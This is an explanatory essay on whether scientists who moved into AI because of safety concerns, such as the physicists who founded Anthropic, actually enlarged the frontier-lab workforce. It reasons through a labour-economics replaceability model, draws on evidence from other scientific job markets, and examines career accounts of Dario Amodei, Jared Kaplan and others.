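# People who moved into AI from physics and other fields because of safety concerns, and whether they enlarged the frontier workforce

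## What is being asked, and the background needed

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained in other fields, such as theoretical physics, neuroscience, philosophy or mathematics. Some of them say they moved into AI because they feared what it could do. They nonetheless took jobs at companies that develop it, and a few people with the same fear now run such companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war (Capital Brief, *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*). More than three years later, Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, found AI leaders still racing to strengthen a technology they acknowledged could be catastrophic.

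Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, as saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something was going wrong. In Amodei's case, the dates count against some commentators' explanation that the warnings about AI are marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the record of an October 2013 debate about AI risk in which Amodei took part, before he worked in the technology industry and before OpenAI existed. It is harder to tell whether people who moved into AI because of safety concerns enlarged the frontier workforce or only took jobs that someone else would have filled.

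### The argument and the vocabulary

The AI risk argument is that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should work to prevent it. It starts from a forecast that AI systems will match and then exceed people at most intellectual tasks, perhaps soon, because models have improved predictably as developers spent more computing power on training them. Nobody knows how to make a system that capable reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and the makers may not notice when it fails to. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares them to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Such a system could do great harm without being hostile. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman observed that almost any goal could make use of resources that people are using, and that people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. Finally, competition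 may push companies or states to deploy systems that they have no good reason to trust.

Specialists disagree about how likely all this is. Alexander summarises a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says he is not worried. Anthropic acknowledges that its expectation of rapid progress may be completely wrong. The argument is compatible with joining a university, a government, a protest movement or an AI company, so someone who accepts it still has to decide where to work.

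A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The *frontier workforce* is all the technical staff of these labs. *Capabilities work* improves what models can do. Examples include training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and research that makes training cheaper. *Safety work* is meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. Interpretability researchers, for instance, examine the calculations inside a model to find out why it produces the answers it does.

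People in the field disagree about where safety research ends and capabilities research begins. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that rate well. The method made models both better behaved and more commercially valuable. Anthropic reports that the AI safety community often debates whether it was "really" safety research, and answers that it was. Any count of safety staff therefore depends on who defines safety research. A safety researcher who joins a frontier lab also enlarges the frontier workforce, even if her work never makes a model more capable.

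Some of the people and money came through *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists choose among *cause areas*, problems such as global poverty, animal welfare or AI risk, and they tend to favour neglected ones, where an extra person or dollar should go further. AI risk looked very neglected in August 2015, when the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed it as a possible cause in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The review put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants. The publication Transformer calls effective altruism and AI safety deeply entangled, and credits the movement with steering much talent and money into early AI safety research, though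 plenty of people who worry about AI have no tie to it.

### Two labs founded in the name of safety

In his 2015 post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he told a conference audience that if he were president, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). By then he was already planning to build the technology. On 25 May he had written to Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (court records in Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought that many of the top fifty or so people would join.

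Altman was making a claim about what would have happened without the project. If AI is coming regardless, a careful builder only replaces a careless one. A worried scientist with a job offer from a lab can reason the same way about that one job. The email also shows that Altman at first meant to recruit people already at the top of the field rather than outsiders.

According to emails that OpenAI (2024) released, Altman planned in November 2015 for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". He also wanted employment contracts to refer to this rule. On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges and no need to make a financial return. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard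 to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used ...".

The announcement contained little else about safety, and one further mention appears in only some copies. In the copy that Conn posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's own page reads "as possible". Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording six days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), where he attacked the plan on safety grounds. He imagined elites who, pleased that no country could monopolise atomic weapons any longer, sent every household instructions for building one.

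For OpenAI's founders, safety also covered who would control the technology. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief technology officer and the research director, wrote to Musk and Altman that the company's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", in an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In July 2017 Sutskever had written that to build safe AGI, OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year, buy far more hardware and grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. In the same message, which OpenAI also released, he wrote that the lab was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas".

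A group that left OpenAI started Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, led the company with his sister Daniela Amodei, who had been vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In its funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company". Greater capability was also part of its stated purpose from the start. Dario Amodei said the goal was research advances that would let the company "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

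Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core views on AI safety*. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models too. On this view, a safety organisation that stayed well behind the frontier would miss most of what it needed to study. Anthropic conceded that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, and that it had first used Claude, its main model, for safety research rather than releasing it to the public. Those precautions limit the spread of results but not the number of people the company hires to do capabilities work.

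By October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the arrangement it describes, the seven co-founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, but a separate trust would choose most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as AI that improves AI, and complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly.

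Google DeepMind fits the description less well because Hassabis and his co-founders presented it mainly as a project to understand and build intelligence. They started DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). Hassabis did take the danger seriously, and in a January 2016 email (Internal Tech Emails) he warned Musk that OpenAI's open approach might increase the risk to the world.

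### Three separate questions

The claim that worry about AI fed the AI industry combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The question concerns *field switchers*, people who enter AI after training or working in another field. A physicist who leaves a university post for a language-model team is a field switcher. The OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic changed employer in 2021 but stayed in AI, so that move was not a change of field. A neuroscientist whose doctoral work already relied on machine learning is a borderline case.

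Another claim is that safety concerns caused the change. This is true only if the person would otherwise have stayed out of AI, since pay, curiosity or a poor academic job market can also bring in a scientist who has such concerns. The concerns can work in two ways. Someone may decide, because of the AI risk argument, that AI matters more than their present subject. Or someone who would have refused to join an ordinary AI company may join a *safety-founded lab*, one whose founders gave reducing AI risk as a main reason for starting it. Amodei was debating AI risk in 2013, and in 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast "I mainly work on safety", as Alexander notes. We would expect that order of events if concern drew him into AI, but it would look the same if he had been heading there anyway.

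The last claim is that the frontier workforce grew as a result. This could be false because of *displacement*, which is when one candidate takes a job that another would have had. *Net addition* is the growth left after subtracting displacement and the people who would have entered anyway.

The answers can differ for the same person, as they do for an invented physicist, Marta. She finishes a doctorate in string theory, reads about AI risk and joins Anthropic to help train its models. She has certainly changed field. But suppose that many of her fellow students were leaving for AI jobs, and that she would have accepted an offer from Google DeepMind if she had never read about AI risk. Then safety concerns affected which lab she joined, but she would have entered AI without them.

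Now suppose that without the argument she would have stayed in physics. Safety concerns then caused her to switch, but the frontier workforce may still be no larger. If Anthropic had a fixed number of posts, she took one that would have gone to a software engineer. If he then went to write banking software, the frontier workforce is the same size as it would have been without her. If he instead took a post at another frontier lab that would otherwise have stayed empty, the workforce is larger by one. It is also larger by one if Anthropic had more posts than suitable applicants and she displaced nobody.

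Safety concerns can enlarge the frontier workforce even when the person they motivate doesn't switch fields. For example, Marta, an experienced AI engineer, might leave OpenAI for Anthropic because she trusts its approach to safety. If Anthropic creates a post for her and OpenAI replaces her with someone from outside the frontier labs, the workforce grows by one.

### What the evidence could show

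Career accounts, such as interviews and personal essays, are the best evidence that a particular person changed field, and when. They also give the person's reasons, though often years later, when it is already clear how the choice turned out. They cannot show who would otherwise have been hired. Staff counts cover far more people but not their reasons. Anthropic states on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience. That half may include many software engineers as well as scientists, and the figure does not show why any of them joined.

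Surveys can cover many people, but at best they establish what share of respondents credit a book, a course or an argument with changing their plans. People are unreliable judges of what they would have done otherwise, and a survey of those who entered AI misses anyone whom the same argument persuaded to stay away.

Evidence on whether safety concerns enlarged the frontier workforce must be indirect, because nobody can observe what that workforce would have been without the AI risk argument. An economic model of hiring can specify when a newcomer adds to the total and when she only displaces someone, but other data are needed to establish which conditions held. Labour-market and publication records can show whether and when moves into AI from a field such as physics sped up, but they seldom include motives. Papers by field switchers and studies of scientists who change field can help show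 how much a newcomer contributes, which headcount alone cannot, since one unusually productive arrival may matter more than several ordinary ones. The people who did the recruiting can say whom they set out to persuade and what they expected to follow, but they have a stake in how their efforts are judged.

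## When a person who changes field adds to the workforce

When Marta, the invented string theorist, joins a frontier lab, the frontier workforce may grow by one or not at all. Effective altruists have long argued about a general form of this problem, which they call *replaceability*. For example, a doctor or charity worker may do less good than they appear to if someone else would have taken the same job. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a post by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses textbook economics to consider how many more jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers for them.

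### From applicants to posts

Suppose that s extra people offer to work at frontier labs at the going rate of pay. The effect on employment depends on how strongly the labs and workers respond to pay. If pay falls by 1%, the labs want to employ d% more people, and the number of people willing to work at them falls by e%. Here e is the *wage elasticity of supply*, and d is the *wage elasticity of demand* without the minus sign that economists usually give it.

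Let the labs employ L people at the start. The newcomers make candidates more plentiful, so pay falls, or rises less than it would have, by a small fraction x. At the lower pay the labs want L × d × x more staff, while L × e × x of the other workers leave or never join. The market settles when the extra posts equal the newcomers minus those who withdrew:

L × d × x = s − L × e × x

This gives x = s / (L × (d + e)). Multiplying by L × d gives the rise in employment:

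**s × d/(d + e)**

The rise in employment doesn't depend on the size of the existing workforce. With 100 newcomers, a demand elasticity (d) of 1 and a supply elasticity (e) of 0.5, the labs would create 100 × 1/1.5, or about 67, posts, and about 33 people would work elsewhere. If the labs had 10,000 staff to begin with, pay would end up about 0.67% lower than otherwise.

Those elasticities are only illustrative. Economists have measured them for few occupations, and the results can differ widely. 80,000 Hours cites one study of nurses that put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and another that put it at 0.1. When d and e are equal, each newcomer adds half a job. In a comment on Kuhn's blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested that each entrant adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs in ordinary job markets.

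If the labs have a fixed number of posts, d is zero and so is the rise in employment. The result is the same if a lab keeps pay so high that it always has more suitable applicants than posts. Marta may still make a difference in that case, because the lab may have chosen her over a weaker candidate. That would raise the quality of its staff but not their number. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats all workers as equally skilled.

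At the other extreme, a lab may hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn called this threshold hiring and gave the trading firm Jane Street as an example. One more qualified applicant then means one more employee, as if d were infinite. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) similarly argues that when a candidate turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves it empty for lack of a suitable substitute. Sutskever's complaint in 2017 that OpenAI was short of smart people to try out ideas fits this description.

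Paul Christiano, who had written his own analysis of replaceability, objected in a comment on Kuhn's post that somebody has to set the threshold. He argued that as good people crowd into an industry, firms raise the threshold and reject later applicants who would once have passed. This objection moves the answer back towards the formula, but it is weaker over a year or two at a lab that urgently needs staff than over a decade in a settled industry.

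If 1,000 newcomers would lead the labs to create 670 posts, each newcomer adds 0.67 of a post on average. Labs don't recalculate pay because one more person has applied, so a single applicant will usually change nothing, but will occasionally lead a lab to expand a team.

### Following the displaced candidate

Suppose Anthropic hires Marta instead of Tom. Tom joins OpenAI, which therefore turns down Priya. Priya joins Google DeepMind in place of Luis, and Luis goes to work for a bank. The frontier workforce is as large as it would have been without Marta. If Google DeepMind had created an extra post for Luis, the workforce would have been larger by one. A chain of any length ends when somebody ends up working outside the frontier labs or when a lab creates a new post.

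The length of the chain therefore doesn't matter. Suppose each rejected candidate has a 20% chance of getting a newly created post, a 10% chance of leaving the frontier and a 70% chance of displacing someone at another lab. Displacing someone only postpones the outcome, so the chance that the chain ends in a new post is 20/(20 + 10), or two-thirds. Following pay instead of people gave the same figure, 67 in 100, in the earlier example. Finding Tom at OpenAI would not prove that Marta's move enlarged the workforce, since he may have displaced Priya.

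How much a newcomer adds to the workforce also depends on how easily other workers leave and where we draw the boundary of the market. Workers with transferable skills leave easily, so 80,000 Hours expects a newcomer to banking or consultancy to add less than half a job. Charity workers care a lot about the kind of work they do, so fewer of them leave when pay falls, and a newcomer to a charity probably adds between half a job and a whole one. Frontier labs employ both kinds of people. A software engineer can work for almost any technology company, while a researcher who wants to train the largest models has only a few possible employers. If Luis had joined a small AI start-up instead of the bank, he would have left the frontier workforce but not the AI industry.

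### Who would have come anyway

The s in the formula should include only people who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier labs. Suppose 100 field switchers at frontier labs give AI risk as their reason, and 60 of them would have joined one anyway. Then s is 40, and with the elasticities used above the net addition is about 27. If concern about AI risk also led 10 capable engineers to refuse frontier jobs, s falls to 30 and the net addition to 20. A physicist who came in 2020 but would otherwise have come in 2023 enlarges the workforce for only those three years.

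How many people would have entered AI anyway depends on which past events we suppose didn't happen. If nobody had ever made the AI risk argument, Marta might have stayed in physics, but Altman and Amodei might also have made other choices. OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist, or might have had different founders, investors and aims. This comparison is the broadest and the hardest to estimate because both the supply of workers and the number of jobs would change.

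We could instead imagine that the safety argument existed but the labs founded because of it did not. Worried scientists would still have wanted to do something about AI. Some would have gone to universities or charities and some to Google DeepMind, while others would have refused to work for any AI company. This comparison isolates the effect of opening OpenAI and Anthropic, including the jobs they created and the people who would have joined no other lab.

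Or we could remove only Marta and leave the argument, the labs and everyone else in place. She needs this comparison when she weighs a job offer, and the formula suits it best because it describes small changes. But adding up these individual answers can mislead. If a lab could easily have replaced any one of its fifty physicists, each of them can truthfully say that it would have managed without her. If all fifty had stayed in physics, though, the lab might have left many of the posts empty.

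### When founders create the posts

People who start a lab change the demand for staff as well as the supply. Suppose a new lab opens m posts that would not otherwise have existed. Competition for staff raises pay, so other labs hire somewhat fewer people and some outsiders are drawn into frontier work. By the same steps as before, total employment rises by m × e/(d + e). With 100 new posts, d = 1 and e = 0.5, the rise is about 33, because employment at rival labs falls by about 67.

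The two effects add together. If the new lab's mission also attracts 100 people who would not otherwise have offered to work at any frontier lab, they account for the 67 calculated earlier, and the total rise is 100. A lab that brings both its own money and its own people therefore enlarges the workforce one for one.

Anthropic's founders already belonged to the frontier workforce, so their move at first enlarged that workforce only to the extent that OpenAI replaced them with people from outside it. Posts that Anthropic added later count towards m only if the money for them would not otherwise have gone to another frontier lab. An investor who backs Anthropic instead of OpenAI may just be moving posts from OpenAI to Anthropic.

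A new competitor may also lead existing labs to hire more, either to keep their lead or to stop good people from joining the competitor. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, modelled the second motive. In their model, an established firm sets pay and hires researchers before its challengers do. It may pay above the competitive rate because making researchers more expensive makes it harder for a challenger to enter and displace it. The tactic works best when higher pay brings few extra researchers into the market.

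To test whether that condition holds, they linked American patents from 1970 to 2019 to the stock-market value of the inventions. When the average value of patents in a research field rose by 1%, the number of inventors in the field rose by only 0.14%. The increase was 0.17% in the years up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards. Fewer new firms appeared in industries where established firms spent more on research.

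The figure of 0.14 is only a rough stand-in for e, because it is based on the value of patents rather than salaries. But if e were that low and d were 1, 100 newcomers would add about 88 to employment, while 100 new posts would add only about 12. Recruiting people from outside would then matter far more than founding another lab. The study covers American industry in general and offers no direct evidence that Google hired more researchers because OpenAI or Anthropic had opened.

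### Evidence from other scientific labour markets

Economists had earlier seen signs that the number of scientists and engineers responds weakly to government research spending. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research and development spending goes on salaries. He compared federal spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, from 1968 to 1994. Pay rose markedly with spending, especially in occupations tied to defence. According to Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This contrast makes it less likely that the gains merely reflected a general rise in engineers' pay.

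Federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, cites Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Romer explains that if the number of scientists is fixed, firms cannot all hire more of them, so the extra money goes into salaries. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30% to 50% too high, and that subsidies crowd out private research by making scientists more expensive for everyone.

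If AI researchers were equally scarce, the labs' money alone would have added few of them in the short run. People who came because of AI risk would have added more, since few existing researchers would have left to make room. But the supply of AI staff is probably less rigid than the supply of aeronautical engineers was, because frontier labs can recruit abroad and hire people who have spent years training as physicists or mathematicians. Romer found that foreigners responded much faster than Americans when universities expanded their doctoral programmes. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning science and engineering doctorates each year rose from about 8,000 to about 10,000, while the number of non-citizens rose from 4,500 to 9,000.

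Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, later studied Goolsbee's question in a group of OECD countries and found that subsidies increased spending on business research by roughly 20% more than they increased research employment. On those figures, the money paid for extra people as well as higher salaries.

American mathematics after the fall of the Soviet Union illustrates what happens when the number of posts barely changes. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran identified 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States and tracked the publications of 29,392 American mathematicians before and after 1992. The two countries' mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and had different specialities. In the 1980s, the Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations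 for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Americans in Soviet-style fields therefore faced much more new competition than American statisticians did, so Borjas and Doran could use fields like statistics as a comparison group.

Borjas and Doran estimate that an American mathematician whose fields fully matched the Soviet pattern published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose fields were unrelated to it. The average American mathematician published 6.8 in that period. They also traced part of the chain of displacement. Among mathematicians who began publishing after 1980, those whose department hired an émigré were about 10 percentage points more likely to move elsewhere. People who left such departments tended to go to institutions that published far less research, and other Americans stopped publishing.

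After 1992, the Soviet émigrés published about four times as many papers each as the average American mathematician, yet total output hardly changed. Borjas and Doran used the Americans' earlier record to estimate that, without any émigrés, output would have been 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The actual figure, including the émigrés' papers, was 9,245, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Jobs were scarce. Full-time faculty in mathematics departments that awarded doctorates grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the first half of the 1990s. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

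Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, suspects that the result reflects the fixed size of journals and departments, and contrasts it with several studies in which skilled immigrants increased innovation. One found that Jewish scientists who fled the Nazis for the United States boosted American chemistry. He also warns that people trained in science may leave for other fields. When Italy opened science degrees to more students, innovation rose, but many of the graduates went into finance, as Luis did.

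Frontier labs, unlike mathematics departments, have had investors willing to pay for expansion. But rapid growth does not by itself make d large. If OpenAI would have stopped at the 200 staff in Sutskever's plan no matter how many good people applied, an extra physicist took a place from someone else, as an émigré did at a mathematics department. She adds to the workforce only if good applicants persuade the lab to enlarge its plan, or if the lab would otherwise have missed its target.

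It is also hard to get scientists to change subject at all. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied this at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH lets many scientists propose their own topics, but it also invites applications on topics it has chosen. Myers measured how closely each invitation resembled a scientist's earlier research and then looked at who applied. Money attracted applicants, but according to a summary by the American Economic Association, similarity to their existing work mattered much more.

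Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft. According to that draft, moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small shift, took four times the funding, or about $1 million extra a year. The published abstract omits that figure but still describes the costs of switching as large. It adds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to make up for the expense.

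Marta's move from string theory to language models is a much bigger change than a move between topics in biomedicine, but she has just finished her doctorate and, unlike many of the scientists Myers studied, has no laboratory, grants or students to give up. His results make it unlikely that many established researchers moved into AI for a slightly better offer. They don't show whether those who came needed an argument about catastrophe to make the move, because a frontier lab can offer a physicist a far larger personal gain than a research grant, which mostly pays for the work.

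## Career accounts: physicists at OpenAI and Anthropic

Several physicists who moved to frontier labs have explained their reasons in interviews, talks and blog posts. They mostly describe curiosity about intelligence, frustration with physics, or friends who already worked on AI. They mention worry about AI risk more often as a reason for choosing or founding a lab than for leaving physics.

### Dario Amodei

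Amodei moved from physics to AI over about a decade. Amodei and Midha (2023) described this move to an audience of start-up founders in *Improving AI*. He had studied physics because he wanted to understand the universe, and AI had seemed like science fiction. Near the end of his degree, he looked closely at Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also read Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who used such trends to forecast human-level AI. Amodei came to think that AI would progress, but the methods of the time didn't excite him and he saw no way to work on it. He chose neuroscience for graduate school because it was "the closest thing to an intelligence that I could actually study".

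Amodei also had a medical motive. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, his father died in 2006 of a rare illness that became 95% curable within four years. Amodei then switched his doctoral work at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology. He studied how nerve cells in the retina work together, and later looked for signs of cancer in proteins as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. He told Big Technology that the complexity of biology felt "beyond human scale" and that AI seemed the only technology that could handle it. NDTV reported that he gave the same explanation on a podcast in 2026. The two motives are compatible. TMTPost's *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的*, a Chinese feature about physicists in AI, quotes him as saying that he had always wondered how intelligence works and whether science and medicine could improve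 people's lives.

His first AI job was at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He had considered joining Google or founding a start-up, but Andrew Ng, who ran Baidu's AI research with a $100 million budget, approached him. Some of Ng's team were unsure about an applicant from biology, until one of them read the code he had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. He started in November 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, so a lab founded over safety concerns cannot have drawn him into the field.

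The AI risk argument could still have brought Amodei into AI, but he knew of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its earliest proponents, for about nine years before he took a job in the field, and he moved soon after the technology began to work. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that by about 2005 he had read some of Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, and thought at the time that it all looked far away. He changed his mind because of AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised the objects in photographs far better than its rivals.

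This order of events suggests that technical progress mattered more than the argument, though the argument may also have played a part. Someone who believes that dangerous AI is a century away has little reason to change career, but might have moved quickly after AlexNet out of curiosity, worry or both. Amodei was at least thinking about the danger by October 2013, when he took part in the debate described earlier.

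Dario Amodei's most useful account dates from July 2017, when he was a researcher at OpenAI and had no company of his own to promote. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had first hoped to understand intelligence by studying the brain. By the end of his postdoctoral work, building parts of an intelligence seemed to him a better way to understand it. When Wiblin asked why AI mattered, Amodei began with benefits such as curing diseases and ending conflict. He then said that AI might go badly, and that reducing this risk was another way for one person to have a large effect. He saw no reason in principle why AI could not destroy humanity, but he called this a "tail risk" and disagreed with people who thought it was the likely outcome.

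Risk played a larger part in Amodei's choice of OpenAI. He told Wiblin that he joined in July 2016 because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ordinary AI research. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) explained that he had sought Amodei out because he was a machine-learning researcher concerned about AI risk. The 2013 debate shows that Amodei was already interested in safety then, although Big Technology dates his interest to his later time at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. There he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems could behave in ways their designers don't intend.

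Even so, OpenAI's founding aims did not persuade him to join at first. He attended the 2015 dinner where Musk, Altman and others discussed starting the lab, but he was unsure about it and went to Google Brain instead. He moved to OpenAI after ten months there. By then he had worked in AI for well over a year, so safety concerns helped move him from one AI employer to another.

### Jared Kaplan and the friends who recruited each other

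Kaplan worked as a theoretical physicist for about 15 years, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young entrepreneurs, Kaplan (2025) said he had gone into physics to find out whether anyone could build a faster-than-light drive. He moved between particle physics, cosmology and string theory and became "a little bit frustrated, a little bit bored" because progress was slow. Friends told him that AI was becoming important. He doubted them at first because people had been working on AI for 50 years, but he eventually changed his mind. He credits his luck in knowing "the right people".

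Kaplan was blunter in a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published. Asked why he worked on AI, he said he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Another co-founder suggested that Amodei had talked him into it. Amodei replied that he had never made an explicit pitch, but had kept showing Kaplan what AI models could do and arguing that they were general rather than good at one task, until Kaplan agreed.

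Kaplan also had an easy way to try the new field. TMTPost reports that he began spending part of his time on machine learning in early 2018, and the Hertz Foundation still lists him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins University. Changing subject, which Myers found to be hard for biomedical researchers, is easier for someone who can start part-time and keep a university post.

In the same conversation, a founder who had been a physics professor, and so must be Kaplan, said he helped start the company because he thought AI was on a very steep path and wanted to build an institution with people he trusted "to try to make AI go well". By then he had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI. He thus gave boredom and friendship as reasons for entering AI, and safety as a reason for leaving one frontier lab to found another.

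Some of Anthropic's founders were friends before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Chris Olah remembered meeting Dario Amodei and Kaplan in the San Francisco area when he was 19 and they were postdoctoral researchers. Another founder, evidently Daniela Amodei, had introduced her brother to Greg Brockman, her former boss at the payments company Stripe, when Brockman was starting OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said many of the seven founders had worked together in the physics community and they had known of arguments about AI safety for years. He called the danger to humanity "part of the motivation for what we do".

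Kaplan also said that he had helped to recruit Sam McCandlish, who joined OpenAI in 2018. McCandlish had earned his doctorate at Stanford studying quantum gravity and, according to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, was a postdoc at Boston University. Neither that profile nor TMTPost gives his reasons for joining. The profile says he worked on OpenAI's safety team. One founder explained in the Anthropic conversation that this team also studied how models improve with size, because its members thought that forecasting progress would make people take safety seriously. A physicist could have joined for the forecasting alone, so McCandlish's work on the team is weak evidence of his motives.

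Tom Henighan, another of the early physicists, co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws with Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and others. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as the model grows. Authorship doesn't show why he left physics, so his motives have to count as unknown.

In the founders' conversation, the clearest example of someone taking a job out of worry about AI is an engineer rather than a physicist. He had worked at start-ups and recalled that in 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but wasn't "great at math". Some advisers told him he would need to be very good at decision theory. He hesitated for about six months, then wrote to people at OpenAI, who told him he could contribute to safety by doing engineering. He said this was basically what got him to join. None of the physicists describes making a similar decision to leave physics.

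Recruitment among friends makes it harder to tell how many people joined frontier labs because of concern about AI risk. Suppose the argument about risk brings in one physicist who would otherwise have stayed away, and each newcomer persuades, on average, 0.4 friends who would also have stayed away. The first physicist then accounts for 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or 1/(1 − 0.4), which is about 1.67 newcomers, including the first. Under the elasticities used earlier, two-thirds of newcomers lead to extra posts, so this adds about 1.1 posts. The friends may never mention risk when asked why they came, so a tally of stated motives could miss the indirect effect.

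Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish appear to form such a chain, but its first link is doubtful because Amodei was already working in AI when he joined OpenAI. Kaplan also says that many of his friends were telling him about AI, so one of the others might have persuaded him. Friends also led physicists to labs that were not founded for safety. Ekin Dogus Cubuk told *Physics Today* (*Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*) that his best friend from university reported doing more theoretical physics at Google than he could in academia, without having to write grant proposals. Cubuk took a one-year residency at Google Brain, which then hired him in 2018.

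Whether these recruits displaced anyone depends on how OpenAI hired. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that the lab wanted only its top choices and didn't lower its machine-learning standard for applicants who cared about safety. He said many people were passionate about safety, but very strong machine-learning talent was scarce. This resembles the threshold hiring described earlier, so a physicist who met the standard would probably have added to OpenAI's staff in those years rather than displaced another hire. Concern about safety would not have enlarged the staff if the applicant fell short of that standard.

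### Physicists who came later

Dan Roberts earned a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He discovered machine learning in about 2010 and later co-wrote a book that applies methods from physics to neural networks. Sequoia Capital interviewed him for *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* on his second-to-last day at the investment firm, just before he started at OpenAI. He said that as a child he never stopped asking why. Physics could address what the world is made of, but he said questions about himself had seemed to belong to the humanities until AI offered a scientific way to ask what intelligence is.

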